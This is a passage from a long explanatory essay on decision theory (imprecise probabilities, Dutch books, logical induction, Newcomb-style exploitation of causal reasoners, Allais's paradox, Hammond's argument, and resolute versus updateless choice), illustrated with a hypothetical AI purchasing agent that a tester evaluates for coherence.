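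Imprecise probabilities also have problems. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone offers an agent two bets in turn on a coin the agent knows nothing about. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Together they guarantee $5, but an agent whose probability for heads ranges from 0 to 1 might turn down each one. Some decision rules forbid refusing both, but some philosophers think refusing both is permissible. Their position resembles the defense of preferential gaps, because the agent can't compare taking either bet with declining it.

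An agent whose probabilities start with too wide a range may also be unable to learn. Suppose the purchasing agent knows that a server succeeds either 99% or 50% of the time, and its probability that the rate is 99% ranges from 0 to 1. After a thousand successes in a row, the range is still 0 to 1, because the committee includes members who started out certain of each answer and members with every opinion in between. If the range had started at 0.01 to 0.99, the same record would have convinced every member that the rate was 99%.

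Learning can even widen the range. Suppose a friend paints over both sides of a fair coin and picks a claim about which you know nothing. She writes the claim on the heads side if it is true and on the tails side if it is false, writes its negation on the other side, and tosses the coin. Before you look, your probability for heads is 1/2. If you see the claim face up, the coin has landed heads exactly if the claim is true, so your probability for heads now ranges from 0 to 1. The same happens if you see the negation. Defenders answer that the writing is evidence about heads for anyone with an opinion about the claim, and the committee contains every such opinion.

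I find the case for imprecise beliefs persuasive for the urn, where the evidence fixes one probability and leaves the others open. But a tester should be careful about treating Ellsberg's choices as proof of imprecise beliefs, because people who make them may just suspect that whoever offers the bet knows more than they do, as Al-Najjar and Weinstein proposed in 2009. A purchasing agent could have the same suspicion about a broker.

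### Bets that lose whatever happens

Dutch book arguments are meant to show that an agent's probabilities should follow the usual rules. They treat the agent's probability for a claim as the price at which the agent would willingly either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) credits the original argument to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti.

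Suppose the purchasing agent gives a probability of 0.6 to "a server is free tonight" and also 0.6 to "no server is free tonight". A broker sells it a ticket on each claim for $0.60, and each ticket pays $1 if its claim is true. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the agent pays $1.20, gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whatever happens. If it had given both claims a probability of 0.4, the broker would have bought the two tickets from it for $0.80 and collected $1, and the agent would again have lost $0.20.

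An agent whose probabilities follow the rules can't lose in this way. Each ticket at its fair price has an expected gain of zero by the agent's own probabilities, and so does any finite collection of these tickets. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain.

The argument assumes that the agent will buy or sell at its fair price, that an extra dollar is always worth the same to it, and that the bets don't change the truth of the claims. It also assumes that the agent will accept each bet regardless of the others. The philosopher Schwarz objects on his blog that an agent may care about the net result of all its transactions. Once our agent holds the first ticket, it can see that buying the second would guarantee a loss, and refuse.

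But even if it refuses, its prices are inconsistent. It would pay $1.20 for two tickets that together guarantee it $1, but only $1 for the dollar itself. The broker's bets reveal this inconsistency, which would exist even without a broker.

Some philosophers argue for the same rules without bets, by measuring how far beliefs are from the truth. *Should we agree?* (2022) calls these epistemic arguments, as opposed to pragmatic ones. For example, we can measure an agent's error by adding up the squared differences between its probabilities and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one). The agent with 0.6 on both claims has an error of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not a server is free. If it had given both 0.5, its error would have been 0.50 either way, so it could have been closer to the truth without learning anything about servers. For this argument, we have to choose how to measure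 error, but we don't have to assume anything about what the agent would buy.

### Changing beliefs in the wrong way

David Lewis devised another Dutch book, which concerns how beliefs change with evidence. Let H be "a server is free tonight" and let E be "the provider announces by six that a large customer has cancelled". The agent's probability for E is 0.5, and its probability for E and H together is 0.4. Dividing the second by the first gives its probability for H given E, which is 0.8. The standard rule, conditionalization, requires the agent to adopt 0.8 as its probability for H if it learns E and nothing more, but this agent will adopt 0.6.

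A broker who knows this can exploit it with three transactions, each fair by the agent's probabilities at the time:

1. In the afternoon, the agent pays $0.80 for a ticket that pays $1 if E and H are both true. If E turns out to be false, the broker refunds the $0.80.
2. The agent also pays $0.10 for a bet that pays $0.20 if E is true.
3. If the announcement comes, the agent now gives H a probability of 0.6, so it sells the ticket back for $0.60.

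| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H | −$0.80 + $0.60 = −$0.20 | $0 |
| Bet on E | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

If the agent planned to move to 0.9 instead, the broker could profit by reversing the ticket trades. The agent would sell the ticket for $0.80 and buy it back for $0.90 if E is true. The agent would still bet on E, now paying $0.05 for a bet that pays $0.10, and would lose $0.05 whether or not E is true. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with the same structure in which the agent loses two cents.

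This argument needs stronger assumptions than the one about beliefs at a single time. The broker has to know how the agent will change its mind in order to know whether to sell the ticket or buy it. The agent also has to learn E whenever E is true. If it sometimes didn't, it might still value the ticket as it did before, and the broker could no longer guarantee a profit. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, argues that the theorems behind such arguments depend on substantial assumptions about what evidence might arrive, and that the arguments for conditionalization are invalid as a result.

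Similar bets would support a much less attractive rule, the Reflection Principle, under which an agent should now adopt the beliefs it expects to have later. A woman who knows that three drinks will make her overconfident about her driving would have to be overconfident before she drank them. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, calls this result unwelcome and proposes a narrower understanding of Dutch book arguments that avoids it. She thinks her proposal leaves open whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

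The agent that moves to 0.6 may therefore have a good reason, such as noticing that it misjudged the connection between cancellations and free servers. The loss shows that its afternoon plan for learning conflicted with its afternoon beliefs, but a tester would need to know more to tell whether the later belief was a mistake. Both Dutch books can exploit agents that satisfy all four VNM axioms, because none of these tickets comes with stated odds.

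### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem connects probabilities with dominated policies, and Wentworth relies on it in his case for coherence. In the simplest version, there are finitely many possible worlds, observations and actions. The agent's policy gives an action for each observation and may randomize. We take as given a utility for each action in each world. A policy is dominated if some other policy has at least as high an expected utility in every world and a higher expected utility in at least one.

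Under these conditions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to every world.

For example, suppose exactly one of two servers, A and B, is working tonight. The agent can try A, try B, or book a slot for tomorrow. Trying a working server has a utility of 1, and trying a broken one has a utility of 0. If the slot has a utility of 0.6, booking it is undominated, and it maximizes expected utility for any agent whose probability that A is working lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If the slot has a utility of only 0.4, tossing a fair coin to choose a server is better whichever server is working, because it gives an expected utility of 0.5 in both cases. No probability then makes the slot the best choice, because at least one server always has a probability of 0.5 or more of working.

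To prove this geometrically, we represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities in the different worlds. Because the agent can randomize, the available points fill a convex shape with flat sides. An undominated policy lies on the part of the surface where no coordinate can increase without another decreasing. A flat plane can touch the shape at that point without cutting into it, and the tilt of the plane gives the probabilities.

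The theorem starts from utilities, so, as Thornley objected, it can't explain why an agent's preferences should be complete. It also evaluates randomized policies by their expected utility within each world, which assumes part of the VNM theorem.

The theorem guarantees only that *some* probabilities would justify an undominated policy, not that the agent's own probabilities would. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that server A is working but tries B anyway. This is foolish by its own beliefs, but the policy is undominated because B might be the one that works. If we also include worlds in which a prankster repairs both servers whenever the agent cancels its order, even cancelling may be undominated. The test is therefore useful only if the tester considers only worlds that deserve to be taken seriously.

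### What a coherent believer can still get wrong

An agent can be badly wrong about the world even if its probabilities follow the rules of probability, it conditionalizes on whatever it learns, and it maximizes expected utility. For example, it can be 99.9% sure that a server is free tonight when servers are free one night in ten. If it gives a claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1, conditionalization will never change that probability.

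More evidence doesn't help if the agent began with unreasonable expectations, which philosophers call a bad prior. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a new server will be free for exactly 100 nights and then never again, and gives the remaining 1% to its being free every night. Both hypotheses predict the first 100 nights perfectly, so after seeing them the agent is still 99% sure that the server won't be free on the next night. No Dutch book can exploit the agent, but anyone relying on it would miss a usable server.

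A tester can detect errors like these by comparing the agent's predictions with results. About 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be true. Passing this test isn't sufficient either, because an agent could pass by predicting the average rate every night and ignoring useful evidence about each night.

The standard rules are also too strict. They give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a fully coherent agent already knows every consequence of what it knows. If the purchasing agent has the job's complete code and data and knows exactly how the machine works, those facts logically determine whether the job will finish within eight hours. The rules therefore require the agent to be certain of the answer, although the quickest way to find out may be to run the job for eight hours. An agent that gives the job a 70% chance of finishing in time violates the rules,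 even though that may be the best estimate anyone could make.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposes a standard that an agent with limited computing power can meet. It describes a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so its price acts as a probability. Every day the market sets new prices, while a separate process gradually proves more theorems. On the first day, the market may price an obscure theorem at 50 cents.

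A trader in this market is a rule for buying and selling shares in response to the prices. We consider only efficient traders, whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. We value a trader's shares on a given day under every assignment of true or false to the claims that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

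This is a weaker demand than immunity to Dutch books. The market may misprice a claim today, and a trader may even make a guaranteed profit from it. But the market must not make a pattern of mistakes that an efficient trader could exploit forever. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why that is enough for learning. If an efficient method could find a pattern in the claims' truth values, and the prices never came to reflect it, a trader could use the method to make unlimited profits.

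For instance, suppose an efficient program writes down a new theorem every day, and the proofs get longer much faster than the market can check them. The market's price for each day's theorem must still approach $1, because otherwise a trader could grow rich by buying the theorems whenever they were cheap. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict certain remote digits of π, a logical inductor will eventually price the claim that such a digit is 7 at about ten cents.

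Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer program can be a logical inductor. Their program gives each possible trader a limited budget and combines them into one trading firm, adding more traders as the days go on. It then chooses prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing from that day's trades. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, but the chosen prices prevent the firm from doing so.

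The program is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor could be wrong about everything the purchasing agent asks it for the next ten years. No finite record of bad estimates would prove that an agent fails the standard, so it is hard to use as a test of any particular agent. The standard is useful because it shows that an agent can reason well about logic and arithmetic without meeting the usual rules at every moment. A tester who finds that an agent gives different probabilities to two logically equivalent claims should therefore ask how hard the equivalence was to notice, and whether the agent improves with more time.

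### How the agent evaluates its acts

Savage's states are features of the world that the agent can't influence. The contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem fit that description, but the agent's choice is still evidence about them. That evidence affects an act's expected utility in evidential decision theory but not in causal decision theory.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that makes causal reasoners lose money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

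Whichever box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3. On average he gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. An evidential reasoner therefore buys neither box.

A causal reasoner values each box using the beliefs he holds before he chooses. The seller can't have predicted that he would take both boxes, so at least one contains money. His probabilities of finding money in each box therefore add up to at least 1, which means at least one of them is 0.5 or more. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 to him, and it costs $1, so he buys it. Once he has paid, his choice is evidence that the box is empty, and he wishes he had taken the other one.

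The seller can also turn this average loss into a certain one. On Monday, before the boxes go on sale, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The causal buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing Monday's offer and buying nothing on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that he can't commit himself on Monday to doing so.

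The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which answers a defender of causal decision theory who might say that no seller could predict well enough. If her accuracy is 55%, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in the boxes she expects him to leave. He will value at least one box at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys is worth only 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. If the buyer is a computer program without access to randomness, a seller who has its code can run it to see what it chooses.

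He could make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin, but under causal decision theory this is never strictly better than buying the box he prefers. The seller can also discourage this by emptying the boxes if she sees him do it.

Some causal theorists might accept that the offer is possible but consider it irrelevant to judging their theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that many will find this reply attractive, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal theorists use to explain what is distinctive about their theory. Others might accept the losses and reject Dutch books as a test of rationality, but this is awkward for anyone who uses Dutch books to argue for expected utility.

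A better reply is to revise the theory. A buyer who has imprecise probabilities and judges each box by its most pessimistic estimate buys neither, because he thinks either may well be empty. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gains $1,000 whatever the closed box contains. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* suggests changing the theory of causation instead. In its version of the trap, the agent goes wrong if it assumes that causes are just physical processes ordered in time.

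Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that causal decision theory recommends buying a box. In the version he prefers, an option is rational only if it maximizes expected utility at the moment of choice, when the agent knows what he is about to do. As the buyer leans toward one box, he gains evidence that it is empty, which makes the other look better. He can't settle on buying neither, because that suggests both boxes are full. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20.

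If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, and Schwarz suggests that the theory may then neither permit nor forbid any option. He also discusses a harder case from Gallow, in which an agent picks one of three boxes and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next one. A predictor has filled the boxes so that, if the agent expects to swap, its own box holds a $100 loss and the next one holds nothing. If the agent expects to keep its box, that box holds nothing and the next one holds $100. Swapping gains $40 either way, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if the predictor is always right, an agent that swaps ends up $60 poorer, while one that keeps its box breaks even. Schwarz answers that the predictor has treated causal reasoners worse from the start, as in Newcomb's problem.

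That answer reasonably defends the agent's choice, but it won't reassure the company that pays for the agent's purchases. If sellers can read a purchasing agent's code, they have a reason to set up the situations in which it loses. Before deploying the agent, the company should test how it responds to an offer whose terms depend on a prediction of its choice, because the company can't infer this from the agent's utilities, its probabilities and its answers about ordinary lotteries.

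## Checking that choices fit together over time

An agent can satisfy the VNM axioms every day and still undermine its own plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices doesn't suit the agent's concerns even though each choice seems to.

### Preferring less money sooner

Suppose an agent values x dollars that arrive in t days at x/(1+t), and ranks lotteries over dated payments by the average of that value. At any moment this is an expected utility ranking, so the agent satisfies all four axioms. Given a choice between $10 today and $15 tomorrow, it values them at 10 and 7.5 and takes the $10. Given a choice between $10 in ten days and $15 in eleven, it values them at about 0.91 and 1.25 and prefers to wait for the $15. On day nine it values both payments at 5, and on day ten it takes the $10 instead of waiting.

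Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and a broker can profit from it. Suppose the agent starts with a claim to $10 on day ten, and the broker swaps it, for free, for a claim to $15 on day eleven. On day ten the broker offers $9 in cash for the new claim. The agent accepts, because $15 tomorrow is worth only $7.50 to it. It now has $9 when it could have had $10 the same day, though it never preferred the $9.

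*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955) shows how to avoid such reversals. An agent that discounts payments by how far away they are will keep to its plans only if each extra day of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. If each day takes off a tenth, for example, $15 is always worth 1.35 times as much as $10 a day earlier, however far away the two dates are. If the agent instead values a payment of x in t days at x/(1+t), a delay from today to tomorrow halves the value, while a delay from ten days to eleven takes off only a twelfth.

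Discounting by calendar date doesn't cause reversals. Strotz's example is champagne on September 26. If he looks forward to it because that is his birthday, its importance needn't change as the day approaches.

Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in being at odds with one's later self, as long as one takes the conflict into account. One way is to remove the later choice, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. The other way is to rule out plans one won't carry out and choose the best of the rest.

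Reversals can arise without a crude dislike of waiting. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that they are unavoidable for an agent that cares about its overall well-being in all future periods, and not only about its pleasures in them. Suppose an agent's well-being each day is that day's pleasure, plus 0.4 times its well-being the next day, plus 0.16 times its well-being the day after, and so on. Tomorrow's pleasure then has a weight of 0.4. The following day's pleasure has a weight of 0.32, because it counts once directly and again as part of tomorrow's well-being, and the next day's has 0.256. The weight falls by 60% from today to tomorrow and by 20% a day after that. If pleasure is proportional to money, this agent also takes $10 today over $15 tomorrow but prefers $15 in eleven days to $10 in ten.

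### Allais's choices

Hyperbolic discounting shows that an agent can satisfy the axioms and still choose inconsistently over time. But many decision theorists think an agent's choices can fit together over time only if it satisfies independence. Their argument usually starts with the pair of choices that Allais devised.

| Option | What it gives |
|---|---|
| A | $1 million for certain |
| B | $1 million with probability 0.89, $5 million with probability 0.10, nothing with probability 0.01 |
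| C | $1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing |
| D | $5 million with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing |

Most people choose A over B and D over C. No utility function fits both choices. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, winning $1 million has utility v, and winning $5 million has utility 1. Preferring A to B requires v > 0.89v + 0.10, which simplifies to 0.11v > 0.10, but preferring D to C requires 0.11v < 0.10.

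*On The Independence Axiom*, a post that argues for abandoning the axiom, defends these choices by saying A provides a floor, which B gives up, while C and D have none. But it also says a large safety net should make people bolder. One reader pointed out that the safety net here is the 0.89 chance of $1 million that A and B share, and that people choose more cautiously when they have it.

Thornley proposed a different defense in the comments. Someone who gets nothing after turning down a sure million may feel much worse than someone who expected nothing anyway. If that disappointment is real, it is a good reason to treat the two results as different outcomes, and the usual choices then don't violate independence. One reader suggested testing this by giving the money to a charity and never telling the chooser how much it received. Another answered that he would still pick A and D. That is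 only one person's report, and Thornley knew of no study that had run this test.

### The same choice in two trees

We can connect Allais's choices to consistency over time by spreading each pair of options over two stages. A chance event comes first and leads to a choice with probability 0.11.

| | With probability 0.89 | With probability 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| The million tree | $1 million | Choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million |
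| The empty tree | Nothing | Choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million |

In the million tree, planning to take the $1 million amounts to A, and planning to gamble amounts to B, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. In the empty tree, the same plans amount to C and D, respectively. Someone with the usual preferences therefore plans to take the $1 million in the million tree but to gamble in the empty tree.

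Suppose she reaches the choice and ignores the branch that didn't happen. She then faces the same decision in both trees. If she would take the $1 million, she abandons her plan in the empty tree, and if she would gamble, she abandons her plan in the million tree. Either way she lacks dynamic consistency, which requires carrying out at each later point the plan one judged best at the start.

### Hammond's argument

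In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned this conflict into a general argument for expected utility. It concerns a rule that names the acceptable options at every choice in a decision tree, and always names at least one. The forum post *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* summarizes his paper of the same name. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary, and Hammond called it very good. It lists five premises:

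1. *Only consequences matter.* If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behavior leads to the same consequences in both, however the trees arrange the choices and chance events.
2. *The rest of a tree stands alone.* At any choice, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole problem.
3. *The rule covers every finite tree* with consequences of the relevant kind.
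4. *Continuity.* A small change in the odds can't suddenly make an acceptable option unacceptable.
5. *State-independence.* If a fact about the world makes no difference to what the agent receives, it makes no difference to what the agent chooses.

Premises 1 to 3 yield a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence and a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Adding premise 4 yields expected utility. With premise 5 and two technical assumptions, the agent also has its own probabilities, as in Savage's theorem.

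Premises 1 to 3 rule out Allais's choices. A single choice between A and B offers the same lotteries as the million tree, so by premise 1, someone who picks A must take the $1 million if she reaches the choice in that tree. By premise 2, she must also take it if she faces that choice on its own. But she also picks D over C, and the same steps applied to the empty tree require her to gamble instead when she faces that choice on its own. The same argument with any other lotteries gives independence in general.

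Completeness seems to come free, because a rule that always accepts something will accept at least one of any two options. A reader of the summary objected that this only lets us describe the agent's behavior as a complete ranking. It doesn't show that the agent ought to be able to compare everything. That is right, but the premises do forbid preferential gaps. Suppose the purchasing agent has no preference between running payroll's job and the laboratory's, even if payroll's costs a dollar extra. We can offer it these three results in different orders:

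- It first takes the laboratory's job or goes on to choose between payroll's job at the normal price and at the higher price. It never ends up paying the extra dollar, so by premise 1 it must not do so in any tree with these three results.
- It first takes payroll's job at the normal price or goes on to choose between the laboratory's job and payroll's at the higher price. Going on might cost it the extra dollar, so it must take payroll's job at once. By premise 1, that is now the only acceptable result in all these trees.
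- It first takes payroll's job at the higher price or goes on to choose between the laboratory's job and payroll's at the normal price. It must go on, but then it may pick the laboratory's job, which contradicts the previous step.

So an agent with gaps has to violate one of the premises. An agent that follows Thornley's rule, which forbids choosing an option worse than one already turned down, violates premise 2.

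Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret. He borrows an example that Savage used when discussing his own reaction to Allais's choices. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. Then he realizes that if he already had the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio. Hammond wants agents to avoid foreseeable mistakes of this kind, rather than bad luck or feelings of disappointment.

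The man finds his mistake by considering the radio on its own. This method works for radios because a radio is worth about the same to him however he comes to be choosing it. Critics of premise 2 dispute whether it also works for risks, so the example doesn't help against them.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Suppose Rosa has the usual preferences, and would gamble if she faced the later choice on its own. In the million tree, she plans to take the $1 million but can expect to be tempted to gamble. There are three standard ways to respond.

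| Chooser | Before the chance event | If the choice arrives | What she gets overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to take the $1 million and expects to do it | Gambles | B |
| Sophisticated | Predicts that she will gamble, and looks for a way to prevent it | Gambles, unless she has prevented it | B, or A minus the cost of prevention |
| Resolute | Plans to take the $1 million | Takes it | A |

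A broker can easily exploit a naive Rosa. If she starts with B, the broker can charge her a dollar to exchange it for A before the chance event, and another dollar to switch to the gamble if the choice arrives. She then has B again, minus the fees.

A sophisticated Rosa wouldn't fall for that, but she would pay a broker $1,000 to remove the gamble from the tree. That leaves her with $999,000 for certain, when she could have had $1 million by not gambling. *On The Independence Axiom* originally said that sophisticated choosers are safe from money pumps. It now includes a correction, added after Thornley objected that they can still pay for something they could have kept for free.

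One reader took this objection to an extreme with the case of a woman who will die in the desert unless a driver takes her to town. He will take her only if he predicts that she will pay him $100 when they arrive, and she knows that she won't pay once she is safe. If she values her life at $1 million, she will give $999,999 to anyone who promises her $100.01 for paying the driver, because that promise makes it worthwhile for her to pay him once she is safe. A resolute woman would stick to her plan to pay the driver, so she would lose only $100.

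*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment on people whose preferences were inconsistent over time. Most were naive or resolute, with naive slightly more common. Very few were sophisticated, meaning that they looked ahead and planned around their own later choices. A tester who assumes that such people plan this way will therefore usually be wrong.

### Whether the past still counts

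The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), he finds that Hammond's appeal to consequences relies on several distinct conditions, including dynamic consistency and separability. Separability, like premise 2, requires an agent to treat the rest of the tree as a fresh problem. A resolute chooser is dynamically consistent but violates separability. She carries out the plan she judged best, so a broker can't profit by getting her to switch halfway.

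Thornley recommends Gustafsson's reply to this. If resolute Rosa still prefers the gamble when she reaches the choice, she acts against her own preferences by taking the $1 million. If she no longer prefers it, she has changed her preferences, and changing them doesn't defend the ones she started with.

Machina (1989) replies in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* that an agent who has run a risk has used it up, but that it can still affect what she wants next. Someone who had curry for lunch may not want it for dinner, although lunch is over. In the same way, Rosa prefers to gamble when that is the only risk she faces, and prefers the $1 million when she has just run the risk in the million tree. She had both preferences from the start, so she neither acts against her preferences nor changes them.

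It sometimes seems right to let a past chance event affect a later choice, as when a parent has one car to give to one of her two children. She would rather toss a coin than pick a child herself. If the outcomes are just "the daughter gets it" and "the son gets it", her preference violates independence, which doesn't allow a mixture to be better than both of its parts. Suppose the coin favors the daughter. If the toss still counts, the parent gives her the car. If the parent ignores the toss because it is in the past, she is back where she started and wants to toss again, so neither child ever gets the car.

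Benja Fallenstein, who defended expected utility in a 2012 post, would say that we have described the outcomes badly. If the parent cares about fairness, "the daughter gets the car after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the daughter gets the car because her mother picked her". The parent's preferences are then consistent with independence, and premise 2 allows her to stop tossing. Fairness is a good reason to distinguish the outcomes, but it's harder to find such a reason in Rosa's case if she wouldn't feel disappointed.

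Machina's view also makes agents harder to judge. If risks that Rosa has already run can affect her choice, we need to know how far back the relevant risks go. A tester who offers her the gamble on Thursday may get a different answer because of a lottery she entered on Monday or one she entered ten years ago.

### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that rational agents may give extra weight to the worse possible results of a gamble. Such an agent starts with the utility of the worst result. For each step up to a better result, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting a result at least that good. This gives expected utility when r(p) = p, while r(p) = p² makes the agent more cautious.

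Suppose Rosa uses p² and values nothing at 0, $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 2.

- A is worth 1.
- B gives her a 0.99 chance of at least $1 million, and a 0.10 chance of the further step to $5 million. It is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.
- C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121.
- D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

She therefore chooses A and D. On its own, the gamble in the trees is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, which is more than the 1 she gets from $1 million, so she would take it. These are the preferences that cause her trouble in the million tree. The formula has no rule for dealing with that trouble, so she still has to be naive, sophisticated or resolute.

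Buchak's theory is meant as an account of how people may rationally choose. Thornley notes that other theories with this structure, such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, are meant to describe how people do choose. A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* reports that Buchak draws an analogy with the ethics of populations. When Rosa picks a gamble, she picks a distribution of fortunes over her possible future selves, and she may care how evenly it is spread, just as someone may prefer a more equal society to one with a higher total. But in an unequal society the poor exist alongside the rich, whereas only one of Rosa's possible selves will exist, so nobody will actually be worse off than somebody else.

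Buchak's kind of caution also matters less to an agent that takes many gambles and judges them together. Stuart Armstrong showed in 2009 that if the gambles are independent and their spread is limited, only their averages matter in the long run, so the agent will behave almost as though it satisfied the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that this fails when gains compound. For example, a bet that raises your wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%, with equal probability, gains 5% on average. But one win and one loss turn $100 into $90, and someone who keeps staking everything will almost certainly end up with next to nothing.

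The post favors ergodicity economics, a theory associated with the physicist Ole Peters in which agents maximize the long-run growth of their wealth, and presents it as a harmless violation of independence. Several readers doubted that it is a violation, because an agent that maximizes the expected logarithm of its final wealth satisfies all four axioms and also refuses to stake everything on some bets with a positive average return. The author answered that agents following the theory use the logarithm only when gains compound, and value every dollar equally when gains add up. Their preference between two lotteries might then reverse because of a component the lotteries share, which would violate independence. Even if that is right, a tester who sees an agent turn down a bet with a positive average return does not yet have evidence against independence, since maximizing expected log wealth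 would explain the refusal.

### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Some researchers propose that an agent follow the policy that looked best before it had observed anything. They call such an agent updateless. Its policy can prescribe different acts after different observations, but the agent doesn't reassess the policy itself.

The usual test case comes from the post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being who can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks you for $100. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once you have seen tails, paying just loses you $100, but an updateless agent still pays.

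People make arrangements similar to paying Omega, though paying may look crazy. A fire insurer, for example, could collect its premiums at the end of the year, and only from customers whose houses didn't burn down. The premium buys them nothing by then, but the insurance was worth having. These customers pay because a contract makes them, while Omega can do without one because it predicts who would pay.

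In a symmetric version, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and someone who never pays gains nothing. This result depends partly on prediction, as in Newcomb's problem, so it is a less decisive argument for caring about what didn't happen than it seems. If you treat your payment on heads as evidence that you would also have paid on tails, you have a reason to pay even if you care only about the world you are in. You have no such reason in the original version, because once you have seen tails, nothing you do can bring you any money.

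Paying Omega is consistent with independence. The paying policy is a lottery with an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, and an agent that ranks policies by average payoff satisfies all four axioms. Paying does violate Hammond's premise 2, because on tails the agent doesn't treat the rest of the tree as a fresh problem.

Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, thinks this undermines much more than one premise. In a comment on *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, he calls expected utility maximization a mistake. As far as he knows, every argument for it assumes or implies that after an observation you stop caring about the worlds where you would have observed something else. He thinks agents that are stable when they reflect on themselves don't stop caring about those worlds.

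His criticism applies to both Hammond's argument and Gustafsson's money pumps, which rely on Decision-Tree Separability. It removes this kind of support for independence, but it doesn't show that an updateless agent should violate the axiom. Fallenstein argued in a 2012 post that such an agent should obey it, even if the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. The argument resembles Savage's about the businessman, who should buy before the election if he would buy whoever won. But Fallenstein's argument assumes that an agent can judge an act separately for each way things might turn out, and an agent may care how well it does on heads compared with tails.

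Garrabrant describes such an agent in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*. It can have several utility functions, and it maximizes a geometric average of their expected values. Suppose the parent with the car has two equally weighted utility functions, one for each child, and each function equals 1 if that child gets the car and 0 otherwise. Giving the car to the daughter scores √(1 × 0) = 0, and so does giving it to the son. Tossing a coin scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so the parent strictly prefers the toss to either of its results. Rosa would never have such a preference, because under Buchak's formula a gamble's value is never higher than that of its best result. The parent also has to be updateless, or at least resolute, to act on the result of the toss instead of tossing again.

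If an agent makes only one choice, which is to pick a policy, that choice can't conflict with any others. A money pump can't be used to show anything wrong with the agent, however strange its policy is. Someone who accepts Garrabrant's criticism therefore needs another way to tell good policies from bad ones, and the rejected arguments for independence don't provide one.

### Judging each decision or the whole policy

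To judge an agent, we have to decide whether each decision must make sense given what can still happen, or whether only the policy as a whole must make sense. These standards require different tests, and an agent can pass either one and fail the other.

To judge each decision, we can offer the agent the choice between $1 million and the gamble three times: on its own, in the million tree and in the empty tree. It should choose the same way each time. A resolute Rosa fails this test. The agent that took $10 over $15 would pass a similar test, because its choice on day ten doesn't depend on how it got there.

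We judge the policy by asking the agent for its plan before the chance event and then checking whether it carries the plan out. Rosa now passes, and so does someone who pays Omega. The agent that planned to wait for the $15 fails because it doesn't wait.

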